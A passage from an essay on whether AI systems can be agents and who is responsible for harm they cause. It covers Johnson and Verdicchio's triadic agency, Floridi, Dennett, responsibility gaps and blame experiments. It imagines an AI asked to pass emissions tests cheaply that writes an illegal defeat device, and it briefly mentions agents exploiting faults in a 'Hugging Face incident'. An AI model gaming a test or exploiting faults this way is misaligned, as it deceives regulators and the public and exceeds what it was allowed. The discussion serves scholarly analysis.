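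The software had causal agency because the fraud depended on it, but Johnson and Verdicchio knew of nobody who had suggested it was responsible. People asked what the engineers and the top managers had intended. The managers said the engineers had installed the device on their own initiative when they realised that the engines could not meet the standard without expensive improvements. But the managers had set the performance and emissions goals, and critics said they had also created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure.

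Johnson and Verdicchio call the combination of people and artefact triadic agency. It has three parts:

- The user wants to achieve a goal and delegates the task. Here this means the managers who commissioned the work, rather than the people who drove the cars.
- The designer creates an artefact to achieve the goal. In this case the designers were the engineers.
- The artefact produces the effects. In this case it was the defeat device.

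The managers, the engineers and the software all contributed to the fraud, but only the people could be responsible for it. A full account of the fraud needs to include both the software that made it possible and the managers' and engineers' intentions, which explain why the software existed.

They then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to get the cars through the test without raising costs. The AI writes a new defeat device. In their view, the AI is now the designer, but it has only causal agency, so it can't be malicious or negligent. An investigator would ask what the managers were thinking when they delegated the task, and whether the engineers who built the AI had considered that it might find an illegal solution. Software agents can now write programs to meet a stated goal, so this part of the scenario is no longer far off.

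The argument that the AI lacks intentions depends on the claim that computation and intention are different kinds of thing. Computationalists disagree, because they think mental states could be computational. Johnson and Verdicchio admit they have no decisive evidence against this view, but reply that its supporters can't show that a machine could have human-like intentions either. Their reply leaves the question open, which is a weaker position than their flat statement that AI is computational "whereas intentions are not".

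Their second reason for holding people responsible is that responsibility is a way to motivate people to behave well, so it should fall on those who can prevent harm. This reason would hold even if computationalism were true, but it doesn't always support their conclusion that only people are responsible. If a future machine had intentions and changed its behaviour in response to blame, blaming it might also prevent harm.

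They also say that, even if a superintelligent machine chose its own goals, investigators should trace events back to a human decision. We don't do this with people. A bank robber would not exist without decisions his parents made, but we don't usually hold them responsible for the robbery. If a machine really had intentional agency, we would need a further reason to treat its makers differently from the robber's parents.

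### Agents without human minds

Other philosophers define agency in a way that doesn't require a human mind, so some machines have it. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed that an agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state.

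The simple thermostat fails this test because it changes only in response to a reading. The sprinkler that adjusts its own watering time arguably passes, because it responds to the soil, starts its hourly check by its own clock, and changes how long it will water next time. But someone who has read the code will find a fixed rule that adds or subtracts one minute, so to that person the rules never change. Floridi and Sanders accepted this consequence. They held that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the features an observer takes into account.

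Floridi and Sanders argued that an artificial agent can be a source of moral good or evil. People could then correct or remove it without supposing that it had a mind or deserved blame. Floridi has more recently described AI as agency without intelligence, because programs such as ChatGPT can complete tasks without understanding them. He therefore agrees with Johnson and Verdicchio that present machines lack human mental states, and differs from them mainly over whether to call such machines agents.

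Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires, in the only sense that matters, if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves by tracing its code, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move.

The intentional stance helps little with a thermostat but much more with AlphaGo, because an observer who knows nothing about the network's weights can predict that it will defend stones worth saving. Even so, that observer could predict only that move 37 would be strong, not which move it would be.

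As Spiegel explains, Dennett thought that being an intentional system was necessary but not sufficient for being a moral agent. A machine could therefore be like an infant or a complex animal, which acts on desires but isn't morally responsible.

Patrick Butlin argued in 2024 that machines trained by reinforcement learning, in which actions earn rewards or penalties, can meet the conditions for a minimal form of agency. He added that machines that search ahead using a model of their surroundings may act for reasons. AlphaGo's search appears to fit this description, although it models only a Go board.

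Leonard Dung compares machines along several dimensions instead of sorting them into agents and non-agents: how much a machine pursues goals, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. On these measures, a Roomba affects the world more directly than AlphaGo, but AlphaGo plans much further ahead, so neither is simply the greater agent. Someone using this method can say what a machine lacks without deciding whether it is an agent.

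### Control and staying alive

Wheeler treats autonomy as control over oneself, which comes in degrees. A footballer can't control the wind, but a skilled one can use it to score from a free kick, so the kick is still under his control. Wheeler builds on three questions from Margaret Boden. How far has a machine's own experience shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour? How far do those mechanisms arise within the machine, instead of coming from a designer's plan? And can the machine reflect on them and change them?

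The learning sprinkler scores a little on the first question. Wheeler illustrates the second question with a simulation by Craig Reynolds in which each virtual bird follows three rules: don't get too close to the others, don't get too far from them, and move at about the same speed. The birds form a flock that can steer around obstacles and stay together, although no rule describes a flock. A software agent that reviews its mistakes and rewrites its own instructions would score on the third question.

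Wheeler thinks full autonomy requires still more, including having one's own life plan and being able to revise it. He suggests that a machine might revise its values by Bayesian inference, a method for updating probabilities using evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a new job will make her happy. She then has a good first week, which is twice as likely if the job will make her happy as if it won't. Bayesian inference raises the probability from a half to two thirds.

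This works well for beliefs about the job. It is less clear that the same process can revise values, because the calculation doesn't show whether happiness matters more to her than money. She needs some standard for comparing the two before she can treat anything as evidence. A machine would need one too, and its designers or training would probably supply the first version, much as parents do for a child.

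Accounts of autonomy drawn from biology set a different condition. Wheeler describes the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Francisco Varela helped to develop in the 1970s. In this theory, an autonomous system is a network of processes that produces and maintains its own boundary. A living cell does this by continually rebuilding its membrane. A Roomba that returns to its charger keeps itself running, but it doesn't make its own battery or repair its casing. A software agent depends on others for its electricity and hardware.

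By this standard a bacterium is autonomous and AlphaGo is not. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that a single-celled organism's reaction to light depends on its species, not on what it has learned as an individual. An organism can therefore keep itself alive by its own activity without governing itself in Kant's sense, and showing that only living things can govern themselves in that sense would take a further argument.

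### Language-model agents

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a definition of an agent that includes people and cats, could include machines, and doesn't require life or consciousness. They propose that an agent's actions and goals must always depend on its surroundings, on what it can do, and on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions must change these in turn. They concluded in 2024 that the best language models were not yet agents, but that memory and tools might help them become agents.

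A chatbot that begins each conversation with the same weights and no record of earlier ones has almost no individual history. Many current software agents come closer to having one because they keep notes, search files and run programs. Two copies with different notes can approach the same task differently. An agent's goals still usually come from a user or a company, although it may set itself smaller goals along the way.

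Researchers generally use much looser conditions for agency in AI than in people, as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) acknowledges. The paper defines "functional agency" by three conditions and applies them to a driverless car. The car steers according to its own state and the traffic around it, models how steering and braking will change its position and speed, and adapts to road conditions. A car could meet all three conditions without having any preference about where it goes.

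*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) links more demanding forms of agency to specific capacities. Intentional agency involves planning, memory and learning, while reflective agency involves introspection and awareness of one's situation. The paper finds plausible routes by which AI systems might soon have these capacities, partly because companies are working on them. Reflective agency is closer to Frankfurt's account, since a being must be able to examine its desires before it can endorse them.

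Some writers doubt that agency is a property of the machine alone. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) lists four conditions for agency and argues that each depends on the frame of reference used to measure it, an idea similar to Floridi and Sanders's level of abstraction. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, go further and argue that agency is a status people give one another, so it makes no sense to say that a model has more of it than last year's. They warn that companies may benefit from calling their products agents, because this can direct blame away from the companies.

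The warning is reasonable, but the argument about agency goes too far. Culture and laws affect how people treat a machine, but not whether it can plan ten steps ahead. Giving a model memory and access to a command line changes what it can do, even if nobody calls it an agent.

### The robot dog and the child

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. If a machine keeps learning after its makers have sold it, he argued, neither they nor its owner may be able to foresee or control what it does.

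Matthias imagined that AIBO, Sony's robot dog, discovers by experiment that galloping makes its battery last longer. While galloping around an apartment, it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias considered this development unforeseeable and concluded that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers gave the robot the ability to gallop and the goal of saving power, so they should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. This answers the example convincingly, because anyone who sells a moving robot for homes can predict that children will get in its way, even if the designers didn't predict that it would gallop.

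Other gaps may be harder to close. After an accident, someone can nearly always name a safeguard that would have prevented it, but designers have to choose safeguards beforehand. KataGo's developers trained it against a known trick, and researchers then found new ways to beat it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI missed warning signs, but the agents also exploited faults the company hadn't known about.

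Makers may still be able to predict roughly how many accidents will happen, even if they cannot predict any particular one. Suppose a company sells a million learning robots, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of injuring someone in a way that nobody predicted. The company should expect about ten such injuries a year, and the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000, so it can reasonably set aside money for the victims. But with a new kind of machine, the company may have no sound estimate of the rate.

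This suggests that paying for harm and deserving blame are separate matters. Under strict liability, a maker must compensate victims even if it took every reasonable precaution. Such a law can ensure that someone pays and gives makers a reason to look for dangers. But liability under it doesn't imply that anyone behaved badly, so Matthias could accept the law and still say that nobody deserves blame.

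In real accidents, the difficulty may be that too many people contributed. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Wheeler recounts that the software detected her about six seconds before the impact and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About one second before the impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but the engineers had deliberately disabled this function because false alarms might have made the car brake erratically. They relied on a safety driver to intervene.

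People could have seen the danger in that arrangement without predicting that the system would learn something strange. Those who might be blamed include the engineers, the company and the safety driver. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where too much responsibility falls on the nearest human operator. A car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, and an operator may similarly absorb blame that belongs partly to others.

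### Whether the word changes who gets the blame

Several experiments have tested whether people blame a robot more when they think it is autonomous. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan showed 164 people descriptions of workplace accidents involving a human and a robot, according to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019). When the description said the human was operating the robot, participants usually blamed the human.

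According to *Who is responsible?* (2025), participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed environmental factors, and an autonomous one almost as much as they blamed the human. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention to use the Robot?* notes that the robot still received less blame than the human. The World Economic Forum's headline therefore overstates the effect.

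These results don't prove that the participants confused operational autonomy with free will. When they were told that a robot was autonomous, they also learned that the human had less control over it, which is a good reason to blame the human less. An earlier experiment by Kim and Hinds is harder to explain this way. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people gave a robot that behaved autonomously more blame or credit even when that behaviour had not directly contributed to the result.

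People can also blame a machine without believing that it has a human mind. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), respondents assigned more responsibility and punishment to autonomous AI and robots than to supervised ones, although they largely regarded the machines as unaware of their actions.

Blaming a machine doesn't always reduce the blame people receive. *Hazardous machinery*, by Dawtry and Callan, reports three experiments comparing reactions to robots and other machines involved in harm. In one, participants attributed more agency to a sophisticated military robot than to a less sophisticated one, and blamed it more for a civilian's death. They blamed the humans responsible for the robot's safe operation about equally in both cases.

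Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tried to change people's perception of an AI system's autonomy. In their third study, 538 participants read about a system that decided which patients to treat first. Some also read that it had learned to do this without explicit rules from its developer. This information had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the system, its developer or its user. But it barely changed how autonomous they considered the system, so the study can't show that perceived autonomy is irrelevant to blame.

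The participants' general attitude to blaming machines mattered much more. Across all three studies, Lima and colleagues sorted participants' written explanations into categories. On a seven-point scale, those who pointed to the machine's own role gave it about 1.8 points more blame than otherwise similar participants, while those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine gave it about 1.4 points less. The first group also blamed the developer slightly more, which suggests that they weren't blaming the machine to excuse the developer.

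Wording that makes a machine sound like an agent has had mixed effects. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports that people gave an AI more responsibility for a picture when the text described it as an artist rather than an artist's tool. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, changed the wording more subtly in a story about a medical chatbot, Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version used the chatbot as the subject of active verbs, as in "made an error", and the other described it as something the company had created.

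The 122 students rated the chatbot's responsibility at 49.9 out of 100 on average in the first version and 49.1 in the second, so the wording made almost no overall difference. In a closer analysis, the active wording increased the chatbot's share of responsibility among students with little experience of AI, but not among the more experienced. Petersen and Almor also report that the active wording reduced the company's responsibility, yet the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording (72.1 against 69.3). That result in particular needs to be tested again with more people.

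None of these studies separates the effect of the word "autonomous" from the effect of the information it gives about who was in control. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) instead varied the roles of the human and the AI. In one version of its story, an AI tells a person to make money, and the person independently decides to hack into banks. In another, they swap roles. Participants gave more blame to whichever one did the hacking.

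By that pattern, people would probably blame Volkswagen's engineers more than the managers who set the goal. If an AI had designed the defeat device, people might blame the AI more than the managers, although Johnson and Verdicchio would hold only humans responsible.
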